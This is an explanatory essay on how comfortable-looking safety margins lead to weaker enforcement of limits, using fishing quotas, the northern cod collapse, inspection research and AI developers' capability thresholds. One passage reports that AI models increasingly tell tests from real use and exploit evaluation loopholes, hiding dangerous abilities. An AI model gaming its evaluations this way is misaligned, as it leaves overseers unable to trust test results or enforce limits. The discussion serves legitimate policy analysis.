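# How apparent safety margins weaken the enforcement of limits, from fishing quotas to AI

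## What does it mean for a safety margin to weaken a limit?

A safety margin is the distance between an activity's current level and the level at which it would do serious harm. Governments and companies protect that margin with limits, such as a cap on how much fish a fleet may land or a ban on releasing AI models above a certain level of ability without extra safeguards. They use measurements to estimate the margin, and these often suggest that it is large. People may then enforce the limit less strictly, and may still be doing so after the margin has shrunk.

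Two decisions show how this situation arises. Around 1997 the International Pacific Halibut Commission, which sets catch limits for halibut off Canada and the United States, raised the allowable catch. *Sustaining Marine Fisheries* (National Research Council, 1999) reports that the commission had learned there were apparently more halibut than it had estimated. In November 2025 Google tested a new AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, for the ability to speed up or automate machine-learning research, which the company treats as dangerous above a set level. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) puts the model's score "substantially below the alert threshold", the point at which the company takes a closer look. The model reached none of the company's critical levels in any field, and Google judged it acceptable to deploy.

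The commission loosened a limit because the stock looked plentiful, while Google kept its limit and found that the model was within it. Neither decision was obviously a mistake, and neither alone shows that a margin weakened a limit. But a margin can shrink quickly. Gemini 3 Pro was also below the alert threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons. Eleven months later, in October 2026, Google wrote in its safety report on a successor model that, without safeguards, it could no longer rule out that the model was approaching the critical level for biological risks (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google had added safeguards in response.

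### Limits, indicators and margins

A *limit* is a rule that caps an activity. The *indicator* is the measurement used to judge how close the activity is to causing harm, such as an estimate of the number of fish or a score on a test of dangerous abilities. The *apparent margin* is the distance from the indicator's current reading to the danger point. The *true margin* is the actual distance, which may be much smaller. A *buffer* is the distance people leave between the limit and the danger point to allow for error.

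Suppose a fish stock can no longer replace itself below 100,000 tonnes. Scientists use an indicator that puts the stock at 250,000 tonnes, but the true figure is 130,000. The apparent margin is 150,000 tonnes and the true margin is 30,000, so the error in the indicator is 120,000. Suppose also that the authorities have promised to close the fishery when the indicator falls to 140,000 tonnes, a buffer of 40,000 above the danger point. If the error stays the same, the indicator will still be at 220,000 when the stock reaches the danger point. That is too high to trigger the closure, because a buffer protects only against errors smaller than itself.

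Here, *enforcement* covers keeping the limit where it is, measuring the activity often and well enough to know when it reaches the limit, and acting when it does.

A catch quota begins with a *stock assessment*, a model-based estimate of how many fish there are and how heavily fleets are fishing them. Scientists can't count fish in the open sea, so they use catch records and research surveys. In the European Union, the Commission makes a proposal based on their advice, and national ministers agree a *total allowable catch* for each stock, the quantity that fleets may legally take. The Council of the EU's *How fishing catch limits and quotas are set* explains that countries receive shares fixed by historical agreement, and that each must keep its fleet within its share. American regulators build a buffer into the procedure. NOAA Fisheries' *Setting an Annual Catch Limit* explains that they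 first estimate the catch above which overfishing is likely, then a scientific committee recommends a lower figure to allow for uncertainty, and finally a regional council sets the annual limit. The federal guidelines, in the text circulated by the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2017), require a limit at which overfishing does not occur and measures to ensure accountability.

An AI *safety framework* is a policy that a developer writes and publishes for its own models. The developer identifies how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a *capability threshold*, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A *rule-out evaluation* is a test meant to show that a model is still below the threshold. It is of little use without good *elicitation*, the effort testers make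 to bring out the model's full ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the companies set capability thresholds and nine name conditions for halting a release, but only seven say they intend to elicit full capabilities when testing.

Fishing quotas and AI thresholds differ most in who enforces them. Ministers set quotas for boats they do not own, whereas an AI developer usually chooses the threshold, runs the test, reads the result and profits from the release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most such risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In July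 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, and to end its leadership's power to override the company's safety advisory group.

### From a comfortable reading to harm

The claim that a margin weakens a limit is really a chain of four claims:

1. The indicator looks comfortable.
2. People conclude that strictness costs more than it gains.
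3. They move the limit, fail to apply it, or check less.
4. The true margin runs out before strictness returns.

Each link can fail, and then the chain does no harm.

An apparent safety margin does not always make people think strict limits are wasteful. Managers may distrust good news, or the law may forbid them to consider the cost. The National Research Council nevertheless saw a standing temptation in fisheries "to assume the best" when the science is uncertain. Profits in fishing are usually a small percentage of what boat owners have invested, and it is hard to give them up for a danger that is only possible. The council thought the halibut revision would make this worse, because people who know that a pessimistic estimate can turn out wrong in their favour find it harder to forgo catches the next time. This is an expert committee's judgement and not a measured effect, but it implies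 that even a real margin can weaken the discipline needed for the next decision.

The conclusion that strictness is wasteful must then change what people do. *Relaxation* means any weakening of a limit, and it takes three forms. Moving the limit is the most visible, since a new quota or a redefined threshold leaves a public record. Not applying the limit is less visible, as when a country lets its fleet keep fishing after the quota is used up, or a company's leadership releases a model that should have been held back under the company's own framework. Checking less often or less thoroughly is the form outsiders are least likely to notice, because the limit on paper stays the same. For example, if an agency cancels a survey in a good year, anyone is less likely to learn when the good years end.

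Relaxing a limit does harm if the true margin runs out before people notice the change and restore strictness. The time left is the true margin divided by the rate at which it is shrinking. The invented stock above has a true margin of 30,000 tonnes. If it loses 15,000 tonnes a year, two years remain, and a three-year cycle of surveys, advice and negotiation is too slow. The National Research Council noted that some real fish populations change so fast that nobody can establish their size until well into the fishing season, while most responses by managers and industry take longer than a season, especially where owners have money tied up in boats and gear. Relaxation also does no damage if the margin really was wide.

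In fisheries that take several species at once, an apparent safety margin can weaken a limit even when no one misjudges the main stock. If fishing is light enough to protect the slowest-breeding species, the others look underused, and the National Research Council described "great pressure" to let catches rise. When catches do rise, the slow breeders decline, even though the other species could support more fishing. As an example of how this can end, the council cites the common skate, which disappeared from the Irish Sea.

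### When allowing more is the rule

Much that looks like relaxation is nothing of the kind. Fishery managers often follow a *harvest control rule*, a formula agreed in advance that sets the permitted catch from the estimated state of the stock. In its simplest form, which RecFIN's *Acceptable Biological Catch (ABC)* sets out, the formula is

permitted catch = harvest rate × estimated stock,

where the harvest rate is the one that gives the largest catch the stock can sustain. At a rate of 20 per cent, an estimate of 250,000 tonnes allows 50,000, and an estimate of 300,000 allows 60,000. The quota has gone up by a fifth, yet the fleet takes the same share of the stock as before.

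More careful rules include the buffer in the formula. Under the Gulf Council's *ABC Control Rule* (2011), which governs fisheries in the Gulf of Mexico, the council chooses a probability, P*, that the permitted catch will exceed the true overfishing limit, then sets the catch at the level that carries that risk. As long as P* is below one half, the permitted catch is below the best estimate of the overfishing limit, and the gap widens as the assessment becomes more uncertain.

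A *planned adjustment* is a change in strictness prescribed by a rule that was set before the reading came in. Such a change may well be right, since a quota suited to a depleted stock protects very little once the stock has recovered, and it reduces food supply and income. The same rule must also cut the catch when the reading falls. Managers who use the rule to raise the quota in good years but negotiate exemptions in bad ones are relaxing the limit.

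A quota set above scientific advice may be unwise, but it counts as relaxation only if it departs from the limit or rule already in force. The British fishing industry's federation argues, in NFFO's *Total Allowable Catches*, that scientists answer a narrow question in an agreed format while managers have wider responsibilities. Readers can accept this point without sharing the federation's interests.

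AI frameworks seldom contain anything as definite as a harvest control rule, which makes it harder to tell a planned adjustment from a weakened limit. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company update an alert threshold after a model sets it off, so that the buffer "remains appropriate", if the company judges the risk acceptable and the model's abilities still "distant" from the critical level. Google may also adjust thresholds or test more often if rapid progress makes the buffer too thin. As a planned adjustment should, the policy was written in advance and allows both loosening and tightening, but it doesn't specify what change should follow from a given test result. If Google raised an alert threshold under this clause, the critical level would stay the same but the closer look would come later, so Google would in effect be checking less. An outsider would have to see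 the company's reasoning to know whether the change was justified.

### Two rival explanations

Suppose a limit existed, the indicator looked good, and harm followed. The margin may have made people careless, but two other explanations fit the same facts.

A limit can fail because people faithfully followed a wrong measurement. If scientists estimate a stock at 250,000 tonnes when only 130,000 are there, a manager who applies a 20 per cent catch limit exactly will permit a catch of 50,000 tonnes. That is 38 per cent of the real stock, even though nobody has relaxed the rule. Such errors are common where fish gather in schools, because skilled crews can keep their catch rates high while the population falls, as the offshore fleet did with northern cod off Newfoundland. Similar errors can occur in AI testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real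 use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A developer could then keep strictly to its threshold and still have no real margin left.

The other is that commercial or political pressure would have broken the limit whatever the indicator showed. The National Research Council described American stocks that fleets had overfished for years despite scientific findings that were widely known and never seriously questioned. In its view, "no amount of scientific information would have changed this outcome". Enforcement failed even more plainly for blue whales, whose numbers gave no appearance of safety. They have had full protection since the mid-1960s, and only about 4,000 were thought to survive at the time of the council's report, yet researchers who tested the DNA of whale meat on sale in Japan found blue whale among it.

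The three explanations predict different behaviour, and they call for different remedies.

| Explanation | After a good reading | After a bad reading | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The margin weakened the limit | Enforcement loosens by more than any prior rule prescribes | Enforcement tightens, perhaps too late | Rules that bind in good times |
| A wrong measurement, faithfully followed | People do what the rule prescribes | People do what the rule prescribes | Better measurement or a larger buffer |
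| Pressure would have won anyway | Enforcement is weak | Enforcement is just as weak | A change in who decides, or in what they stand to gain |

In real cases, pressure to relax a limit and an apparent safety margin often act together. A fishing fleet may want a larger catch every year but be allowed one only after a favourable stock assessment. The pressure is then constant, but it succeeds only when there appears to be a margin. The best evidence therefore comes from comparing how the same institution, under much the same pressure, enforces a limit when readings are good and when they are bad. A single collapse after a run of good readings cannot establish that the apparent margin weakened the limit, even if it seems to fit that explanation closely.

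## Why do people relax a limit when things look safe?

Enforcing a limit costs money every year, while the harm it prevents may come once in a generation or never. When measurements suggest that things are safe, enforcement costs just as much but its benefit is harder to see. People may then relax the limit because they have reasoned soundly that it is no longer worth the cost, because they have misjudged the risk, or because they are giving in to others who always wanted it gone.

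### What an inspection is worth

Economists usually start from Gary Becker's 1968 essay on crime, which treated breaking a rule as a choice: people weigh what they would gain against the punishment they expect. Andersen and Sutinen applied the idea to fishing in 1985, and Hannesson (2008), in *When is fish quota enforcement worth while?*, used it to study the Arctic cod that Norway and Russia share. In his model a firm keeps to its quota only if

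gain from overfishing < chance of detection × fine.

Suppose a skipper would gain 4 from overfishing and the fine is 20. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the expected fine is 5 and the skipper stays within the quota. If they catch only one in ten, the expected fine falls to 2 and overfishing becomes profitable. In Hannesson's model, the fine is the same however much a skipper overfishes, so one who breaks the quota at all will keep fishing until the next tonne would cost more to catch than it would sell for. A modest cut in inspection can therefore produce a large rise in the catch. The model leaves out conscience, which Hannesson grants may restrain some kinds of offender. He thinks it does little to prevent overfishing, but offers no evidence for this.

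Inspections use up staff, ships and money, whereas a fine only transfers money. In theory, the cheapest policy is therefore an enormous fine with very few inspections. But societies will not ruin a skipper over a few tonnes of cod, so regulators have to decide how many inspections to pay for. Perfect enforcement is unlikely to be worth its cost, a result Hatcher and Nøstbakken credit to Sutinen and Andersen in *Quota setting and enforcement choice in a shared fishery*.

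When an indicator improves, a regulator may conclude that inspections are no longer worth their cost. In a hypothetical case, an inspection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 if it finds a violation that would have done harm. The chance of a violation is 0.2. If the regulator believes that one violation in ten does harm, the inspection is worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2, twice its cost. If the indicator then improves and the regulator comes to believe that only one violation in fifty does harm, the inspection is worth 0.2 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.4. This is less than its cost, so a regulator who weighs costs against benefits will stop inspecting.

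Suppose that the indicator was wrong and the true chance is still 10 per cent, and that the chance of a violation rises to 0.6 once people notice that nobody is checking. The expected loss is now 0.6 × 0.1 × 100 = 6, compared with 2 if people had gone on behaving as before, and the regulator has saved only the inspection cost of 1. A regulator who foresaw this response would have kept inspecting even while believing the lower figure, because the expected loss of 0.6 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.2 would still exceed that cost. By stopping inspections, the regulator also lost its way of learning about violations.

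Enforcement can loosen in good years even when nobody misreads anything. In Hatcher and Nøstbakken's model, two countries share a fish stock and each decides how hard to police its own fleet. If a country looks only at the current year, its best level of enforcement, measured as the chance of inspecting and fining a firm that lands too much, is

δ/f − ωcq²/(xf²),

where δ is how much the country minds exceeding its quota, f the rate of the fine, ω the cost of enforcement, c the cost of fishing, q the quota and x the size of the stock. Now let the quota be a fixed share k of the stock, as under the simplest harvest control rules. Then q = kx, and the second term becomes ωck²x/f². That term grows with the stock, so enforcement falls as the stock rises. The result depends on an assumption that countries care about the excess as a proportion of the quota. A surplus tonne then matters less when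 the quota is large, while an inspection costs what it always did.

In the same model, countries have a reason to raise the limit itself. A higher total allowable catch saves on enforcement, and the countries that care most about staying within their quotas save the most, so they have the greatest incentive to argue for one.

Whether lighter enforcement in good years does harm depends on how tempted fishers are to overfish. Hannesson showed that if the cost of catching a tonne depends little on how many fish are left, overfishing becomes less tempting as the stock grows, because the quota grows too, and more tempting as the stock shrinks, when the stock can least withstand it. A government that cuts its inspectorate in good years may therefore see nothing go wrong until the quota falls. These results come from model fleets and don't show how often real governments behave this way.

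### Learning from escapes

The calculation above takes as given how likely people think harm is. Psychologists have studied how people form that belief, and much of their research concerns near-misses, events that could well have ended in disaster but by luck did not. A well-known example is the space shuttle flights that landed safely with damaged O-ring seals before the loss of *Challenger*.

In a laboratory study reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, a near-miss or failure. Participants rated the manager with the near-miss about as highly as the successful one, even though chance had helped avert failure, and rated both significantly higher than the manager who failed.

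In further experiments by Dillon and Tinsley, people who knew of a near-miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules, so one can change without the other. If they are right, an organisation can keep the same figure in its risk assessment while its staff behave as though the risk had fallen, and anyone who audits only the assessment will miss the change.

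How people respond to a near-miss depends partly on the damage they can see. Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) describes an experiment on a hurricane threat. People who had heard of an earlier, harmless near-miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who had heard nothing. A near-miss with a conspicuous bad side did not have this effect. The harmless near-misses made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk. In an article on PreventionWeb, the researchers call a near-miss "resilient" if it makes a system look robust and "vulnerable" if it makes it look fragile. The same storm can be either, depending on what people notice about it.

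That distinction may explain a result that seems to point the other way. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) pooled seven experiments in which 841 undergraduates repeatedly chose which house to live in on a simulated map. Two of the three villages paid slightly more but carried a 0.9 per cent chance per round that disaster would strike any given house. When disaster hit neighbouring houses but spared their own, some players moved to reduce their exposure. The effect was small, and much weaker than the effect of losing their own house. These players could see the blackened squares next door, which makes their escapes closer to the vulnerable kind.

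A regulator with a large apparent margin may never have had a scare, so experiments on rare events are more relevant here. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a set of choices between two gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click them as often as they liked to see the outcomes before choosing one to play for real money.

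One of the six problems resembles a decision about enforcement. Students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is a slightly larger loss on average. Of those who read the odds, 64 per cent accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28 per cent of those who learned by clicking. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if experience leads people to give rare events too little weight.

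Part of the explanation is that small samples often miss rare events. The typical student clicked 15 times per problem, about seven times on each button, and an event with a 10 per cent chance fails to turn up in seven draws 48 per cent of the time. Hertwig and colleagues found that 78 per cent of students saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied. When the rare event was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the gamble that contained it 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

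Some critics argue that people neglect rare dangers only because they have seen a small sample, which they weigh correctly. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error does not fully explain the neglect. The dispute matters to regulators mainly because, if small samples are the whole problem, pooling the records of many fisheries or companies should fix it. But the players in Liang and colleagues' experiments had the true odds on the screen throughout and still took risks that lowered their average score. In the half of the game where the safe village gave 10 points a round and the dangerous ones averaged about 7.5, they chose a dangerous village 48 per cent of the time.

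Hertwig and colleagues counted an event as rare if its probability was 20 per cent or less. The disasters that limits are meant to prevent are usually much rarer. If a collapse has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, 82 per cent of decades will pass without one. An official could spend a whole career enforcing the limit and never see a collapse.

### The last kitchen an inspector saw

Laboratory subjects are untrained and play for small sums, but food inspectors' records show how professionals behave at work. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed 12,017 inspections of restaurants and other food businesses by 86 inspectors in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. They compared the same inspector's visits to the same business, so the result could not come from some kitchens always being dirtier or some inspectors always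 being stricter.

Inspectors cited 1.51 per cent more violations at a business for each extra violation they had cited at the previous one. What an inspector found in one kitchen is no evidence about the hygiene of another, so the change seems to be in the inspector. The effect is small. An inspector who has just left a kitchen with no violations will cite about 7 per cent fewer at the next than one who has just left a kitchen with five, and the average inspection finds only 2.4.

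The researchers also looked at whether the previous business had improved or got worse since its own last inspection. Inspectors cited 8 per cent more violations at the next place after a marked deterioration, but a marked improvement had no detectable effect. This fits better with the view that inspectors always miss some violations and look harder for a while after bad news than with the view that good news makes them lax. A long run of good results would then do harm because inspectors would get no bad news to make them look harder. The published version of the study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020), also describes the effect as stronger after deterioration than after improvement.

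Tiredness mattered at least as much as recent results. Each further inspection in a day yielded 3.15 per cent fewer citations, or about 9 per cent fewer by the fourth visit. Inspections that were likely to run past the end of the shift yielded 5 per cent fewer. These declines had nothing to do with how safe things looked. When checks become less thorough, the first explanation to consider is that the people doing them were overworked.

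Familiarity also seems to reduce what inspectors report. In Ibanez and Toffel's data, inspectors who returned to a business cited 11 per cent fewer violations than inspectors who had not been there before. Jin and Lee, in *A Tale of Repetition*, found a larger gap in Florida's restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010, where inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27 per cent more violations in the raw data. They ruled out the possibility that restaurants had captured their regular inspectors. The best explanations were that inspectors paid closer attention on a first visit, and that restaurants learned what their usual inspector cared about and cleaned accordingly. This second effect makes violation counts less reliable even if no one relaxes, because a kitchen can satisfy its regular inspector and still be dirty where that inspector never looks.

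### Misjudged stocks

In the cases so far, people knew roughly how the danger worked but misjudged how likely it was. With a living resource, they may also misjudge how it works. A fish stock is like a bank account that pays interest. The catch is a withdrawal, and the stock's growth is the interest, which depends on the balance. Imagine a stock of 200,000 tonnes that grows by 10 per cent a year, from which a fleet takes 30,000 tonnes a year. After one year the stock has fallen by only 5 per cent, to 190,000 tonnes, and the catch has not fallen at all. After five years the stock is down to about 139,000 tonnes. At the start, the manager could have stopped the decline by cutting the catch by a third, to 20,000 tonnes. Now the manager would have to cut it by more than half, to about 13,900 tonnes, which would only hold the stock at its lower level.

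People can overfish even without rivals, although the usual explanation is the tragedy of the commons, in which each boat takes too much because the others will take whatever it leaves. In Erling Moxnes's *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, each had sole control of an identical simulated fish stock that nobody had yet fished. They built too many boats, ending up on average with 60 per cent more capacity than they needed and a stock 15 per cent below its best level.

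This experiment began with as large a margin as a manager could have, and the subjects overbuilt. The margin may not have been to blame, since subjects in an earlier experiment also allowed too much without one. *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* (Moxnes, 1996) describes that experiment, in which subjects set reindeer quotas for a district where overgrazing had already stripped most of the lichen that the animals eat in winter. Every subject still allowed too many reindeer. Moxnes attributes this to static thinking, meaning that people judged the herd against the lichen available at the time and neglected how slowly it grows back.

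The two experiments suggest that people misunderstand stocks and flows whether things look good or bad. Moxnes's work is therefore better evidence that people make honest mistakes while trying to keep a limit than that they relax it when things look safe. A large margin lets the mistake go on longer. Someone who misjudges a depleted pasture sees the consequences fairly soon, but someone who misjudges a full stock can keep buying boats for years before the consequences appear.

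### Pressure in one direction

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, thought that pressure from bosses, creditors and competitors mattered more than any individual's errors. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured an organisation's work as moving within three boundaries: bankruptcy, more work than staff can bear, and accidents. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, while workers find easier ways to do things to avoid overload. Both push the work towards the accident boundary, and it drifts that way unless something pushes back.

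The drift is hard to notice because well-run systems have several defences. If a plant has two independent alarms and the crew stops testing one, nothing goes wrong, because the other still works. The crew concludes that the test was a waste of time. Another crew, unaware of this, may conclude the same about the second alarm. On Rasmussen's account, a large margin can itself erode this way, because each shortcut is harmless as long as everyone else's defences hold. He even argued that working close to a visible boundary may be safer than requiring a wide margin that will erode unpredictably under pressure.

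Rasmussen based his account of drift on studies of major accidents, and it is more a way of describing organisations than a tested theory. He did not measure how fast organisations drift or how many resist it. Anyone who works backwards from a disaster will nearly always find shortcuts, and would probably find many of the same ones in plants that never had an accident. The account does clearly imply that organisations can drift without any evidence that they are safe, as long as no reading signals danger.

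*Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, 1993) describes a ratchet in fisheries, in which good years add fishing capacity that bad years cannot remove. Suppose that 100 boats each need to catch 500 tonnes a year to break even, and the quota is 50,000 tonnes. A few good years raise the quota to 60,000, and owners add 20 boats. When the stock returns to normal, the quota should too. But 120 boats sharing 50,000 tonnes would get about 417 each, and all of them would lose money. The owners have loans and the crews have mortgages, so the government finds it easier to pay subsidies or set the quota too high than to let boats go out of business.

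The higher quota can cause harm later even if nobody misread the stock and the increase was planned and entirely correct. The harm comes when the quota has to go back down, because the good years have made strict limits harder to impose. Weak enforcement can add to the difficulty. Hannesson thought it highly likely that lax enforcement encourages firms to invest in the capacity to overfish, though he did not model it. If so, a period of light inspection leaves a larger fleet, whose owners have a stronger motive to resist when the inspectors return.

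Ludwig and his co-authors based their account on the history of several industries and ran no statistical test. Moxnes's experiment supports part of that account, since his subjects overbuilt even without competitors. It cannot support the political part, because the experiment included no lobbying for subsidies.

### Less checking, fewer findings

Cutting back on checks can look like the right decision afterwards because fewer checks can find fewer violations, even when more people are breaking the rule. Imagine 1,000 businesses, of which 200 are breaking a rule. Inspectors visit 500 a year and find 100 violations. The agency then halves its visits to 250, and over the next few years the number of offenders rises to 300. Inspectors who are as careful as before will now find 75 violations a year. The annual total has fallen by a quarter, although the number of offenders has risen by half.

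A careful reader could spot the problem by looking at violations per visit, which have risen from 20 to 30 per cent, but only if the visits are as thorough as before. If the remaining inspectors are hurried and catch only six violations in ten, they will find 45, or 18 per cent of visits. The total and the rate will then both have fallen, and the agency will have what looks like good evidence for cutting inspections again.

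Field studies have found parts of this loop. Makofske, an economist at Colgate University, found that restaurant inspectors under-reported some violations by 31 to 90 per cent when those violations were likely to affect a restaurant's letter grade. Their reports made the restaurants look cleaner than they were. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research by Peter Madsen, which found that NASA staff catalogued near-misses better when leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. A drop in reported near-misses may therefore mean that flights have become safer, or that employees think their managers do not want to hear about them.

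These studies do not trace the full loop, in which a good result leads to fewer checks, then fewer findings, then fewer checks again. Some agencies schedule inspections in a way that keeps good results from reducing the number of checks. The food inspectors whom Ibanez and Toffel studied worked from due dates, and the time between visits depended on how risky a business's type of cooking was, so a clean report did not delay the next visit. In such a system, a good result can weaken enforcement only by making inspectors look less carefully once they arrive, which may be one reason the effects in that study are so modest.

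### When relaxing is the right choice

Most relaxation seems defensible. Strictly enforcing a rule that currently prevents no harm wastes money that could prevent harm elsewhere, and it wears out the patience of the people who have to obey. On this view, when regulators loosen enforcement after a good reading, that alone shows only that they respond to evidence.

The argument is good if the indicator accurately describes conditions both now and after the rule is eased. In the inspection example, suppose the chance that a violation does harm has in fact fallen to 2 per cent. Stopping inspections saves 1 and adds an expected loss of 0.4 if people behave as before. If the chance of a violation rises to 0.6, the expected loss is 1.2, and the regulator is worse off for stopping even though the reading was correct. If the true chance of harm is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 0.6 even with the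 extra violations, and stopping is right.

How quickly strictness can return also matters. In the last case, the regulator gains 0.4 a year by stopping inspections. If the chance of harm then jumps to 10 per cent, each year before inspections resume costs 6, where inspecting would have cost 1. That net loss of 5 cancels more than twelve years of savings. The ratchet and the loop both lengthen the delay, because the ratchet gives people more to lose from a return to strictness and the loop hides the reason for one.

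The harm must also be reversible. Averaging over many inspections makes sense when the losses are separate and bearable, because savings in most years can then make up for damage in a few. But if a fish stock fails to recover, the catches of all later years are lost too. The loss is then far greater than 100, and there may be no later fishing years in which to make it up.

Restaurant inspection comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. An inspector can see most of what matters, the next visit is usually months away, and a dirty kitchen can be cleaned the same day, although a customer it has poisoned may not recover. A fishery is much further from meeting them if its stock assessment is uncertain, its fleet is in debt and its fish take years to mature.

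## How did Canada overfish its northern cod under a quota?

Northern cod is the stock of Atlantic cod that lives off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, when foreign trawlers took most of the fish. In 1977 Canada declared a fishing zone 200 nautical miles wide and took charge of nearly the whole stock. It then set a quota every year on the advice of its own scientists. In July 1992 it closed the fishery because so few cod were left.

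Complacency explains only part of the collapse, though the collapse is a standard example of it. Until 1988, ministers mostly followed advice that was much too optimistic. From 1989, they knew of the danger and still let the fleets catch far more than the scientists advised.

### A stock that seemed to be recovering

Quotas had already failed once, in the 1970s, when an international commission set them for northern cod but overestimated both the stock and its growth. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*, the harvestable stock fell by 82 per cent between 1962 and 1977.

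Canada therefore began with a depleted stock and a stated intention to be careful. A planning text quoted in a study from the fishers' union, FFAW-Unifor (2024), called for a conservative quota to let the cod rebuild. It also said that a catch of 350,000 to 400,000 tonnes would bring Canada the greatest benefit, and warned against trying to solve all the coast's economic and social problems with a limited supply of fish.

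The government's harvest target in the 1980s, known as F0.1, was also fairly cautious. It is the fishing rate at which a little more fishing adds only a tenth as much to the catch as it would in an unfished stock. For northern cod, that meant taking roughly a fifth of the fishable stock each year. The table gives rounded figures in tonnes.

| Year | Stock, as scientists then saw it | Scientific advice | Quota | Catch |
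|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Badly depleted | Keep catches low to allow rebuilding | 160,000 | 173,000 |
| 1984–88 | Growing | Take about a fifth of the fishable stock | 256,000–266,000 | 230,000–270,000 |
| 1989 | In serious decline, and far smaller than once believed | 125,000 | 235,000 | 250,000 |
| 1990–91 | Much reduced | Bring fishing down towards the target rate | 199,000, then 190,000 | 219,000, then 172,000 |
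| 1992 | Falling drastically | Cut catches sharply | 185,000, then 120,000, then closure | 40,000 |

Stock assessments after 1977 were much too high, so the rise in the quota looked like a planned adjustment to a growing stock. In 1990, an independent panel under Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University in Newfoundland, concluded that the fleets had been fishing at more than double the target rate.

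### Good catches offshore, poor catches inshore

Two fleets fished the same cod. Inshore crews worked from small boats, mostly in summer, with traps, nets and lines set near the coast, and had to wait for the fish to come to them. Offshore trawlers went out in winter to where the cod gathered before spawning. A trawler's catch per hour depends on how densely the fish are packed in each group, so it can stay high while the number of groups falls.

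The inshore catch fell year after year even though crews fished harder. The conservation group Oceans North adds in *Twenty-seven years after the cod collapse, we still haven't learned our lesson* (2019) that trawlers still had good catch rates but were working a smaller area further south. The cod were also getting smaller and maturing younger, both common signs of a heavily fished stock.

Government scientists had a second indicator, a yearly survey by research vessels. These vessels tow their nets through poor grounds as well as good ones, so the survey should show when the cod's range is shrinking, even if trawlers still find plenty of fish in the areas that remain. But the survey relies on relatively few tows, and its results fluctuate from year to year. From 1987 they dropped steeply. Oceans North's *Will Northern Cod's Past Also Be Its Future* (2019) includes a first-person account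 of how it seemed that a low result might be an outlier, since the models showed the stock growing. The government did not change the quota until the 1988 survey removed the doubt.

The usual explanation for the overestimate is that scientists relied too much on the trawlers' catch rates. The National Research Council accepts this, citing the fishery scientists Walters and Maguire, and gives it as a reason to prefer surveys independent of the fleet. But Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod*, objected that researchers had not checked all the supposed lessons of the collapse against the data, and re-estimated the historical population to test this one. As a remedy, better use of catch rates would have helped in 1985 but not in 1989, when scientists had already estimated the stock roughly correctly and ministers overruled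 them.

The inshore fishers' association commissioned a report in 1986 or 1987 that suggested the fisheries department was overestimating the cod stock by more than 100 per cent. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992* says that the association then sued, prompting the department to review its own work, and that the review confirmed the finding in 1989. A government task group had agreed in 1987 that earlier estimates were too high, but it still thought the stock had grown since 1977.

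The department was slow to listen to inshore fishers for several reasons. In *Fishing for Truth*, a study of its assessments from 1977 to 1990, the sociologist Alan Christopher Finlayson argued that the data allowed more than one reading, and that the scientists' institutional position helped decide which one they adopted. The fishers' reports were stories about particular bays, and the scientists' models had no place for such evidence. The scientists could also easily suppose that cold water was keeping the fish offshore. The fishers were right, even though they had an interest in getting the trawlers to catch less.

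### What ministers did with the bad news

By February 1989 the scientists had revised their estimate, and the catch that matched the government's own target was 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous year's quota of 266,000. The government cut the quota to 235,000 tonnes, still nearly twice what the scientists advised, though The Canadian Encyclopedia describes it as ignoring the recommendation. The fleets, including foreign boats just outside the Canadian zone, caught more than the new quota.

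The reason was jobs. The account published by Oceans North describes a meeting at Ottawa airport that February with Richard Cashin, then president of the fishers' union, who had brought a delegation to tell the minister what deep cuts would do to Newfoundland. The writer concedes that they were right about the damage, because a couple of thousand plant workers and trawler crew would have lost their jobs. Few of them had other work to go to. Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), a think-tank's attack on political control of the fishery, cites an official finding that 83 per cent of the province's fishermen had not finished secondary school.

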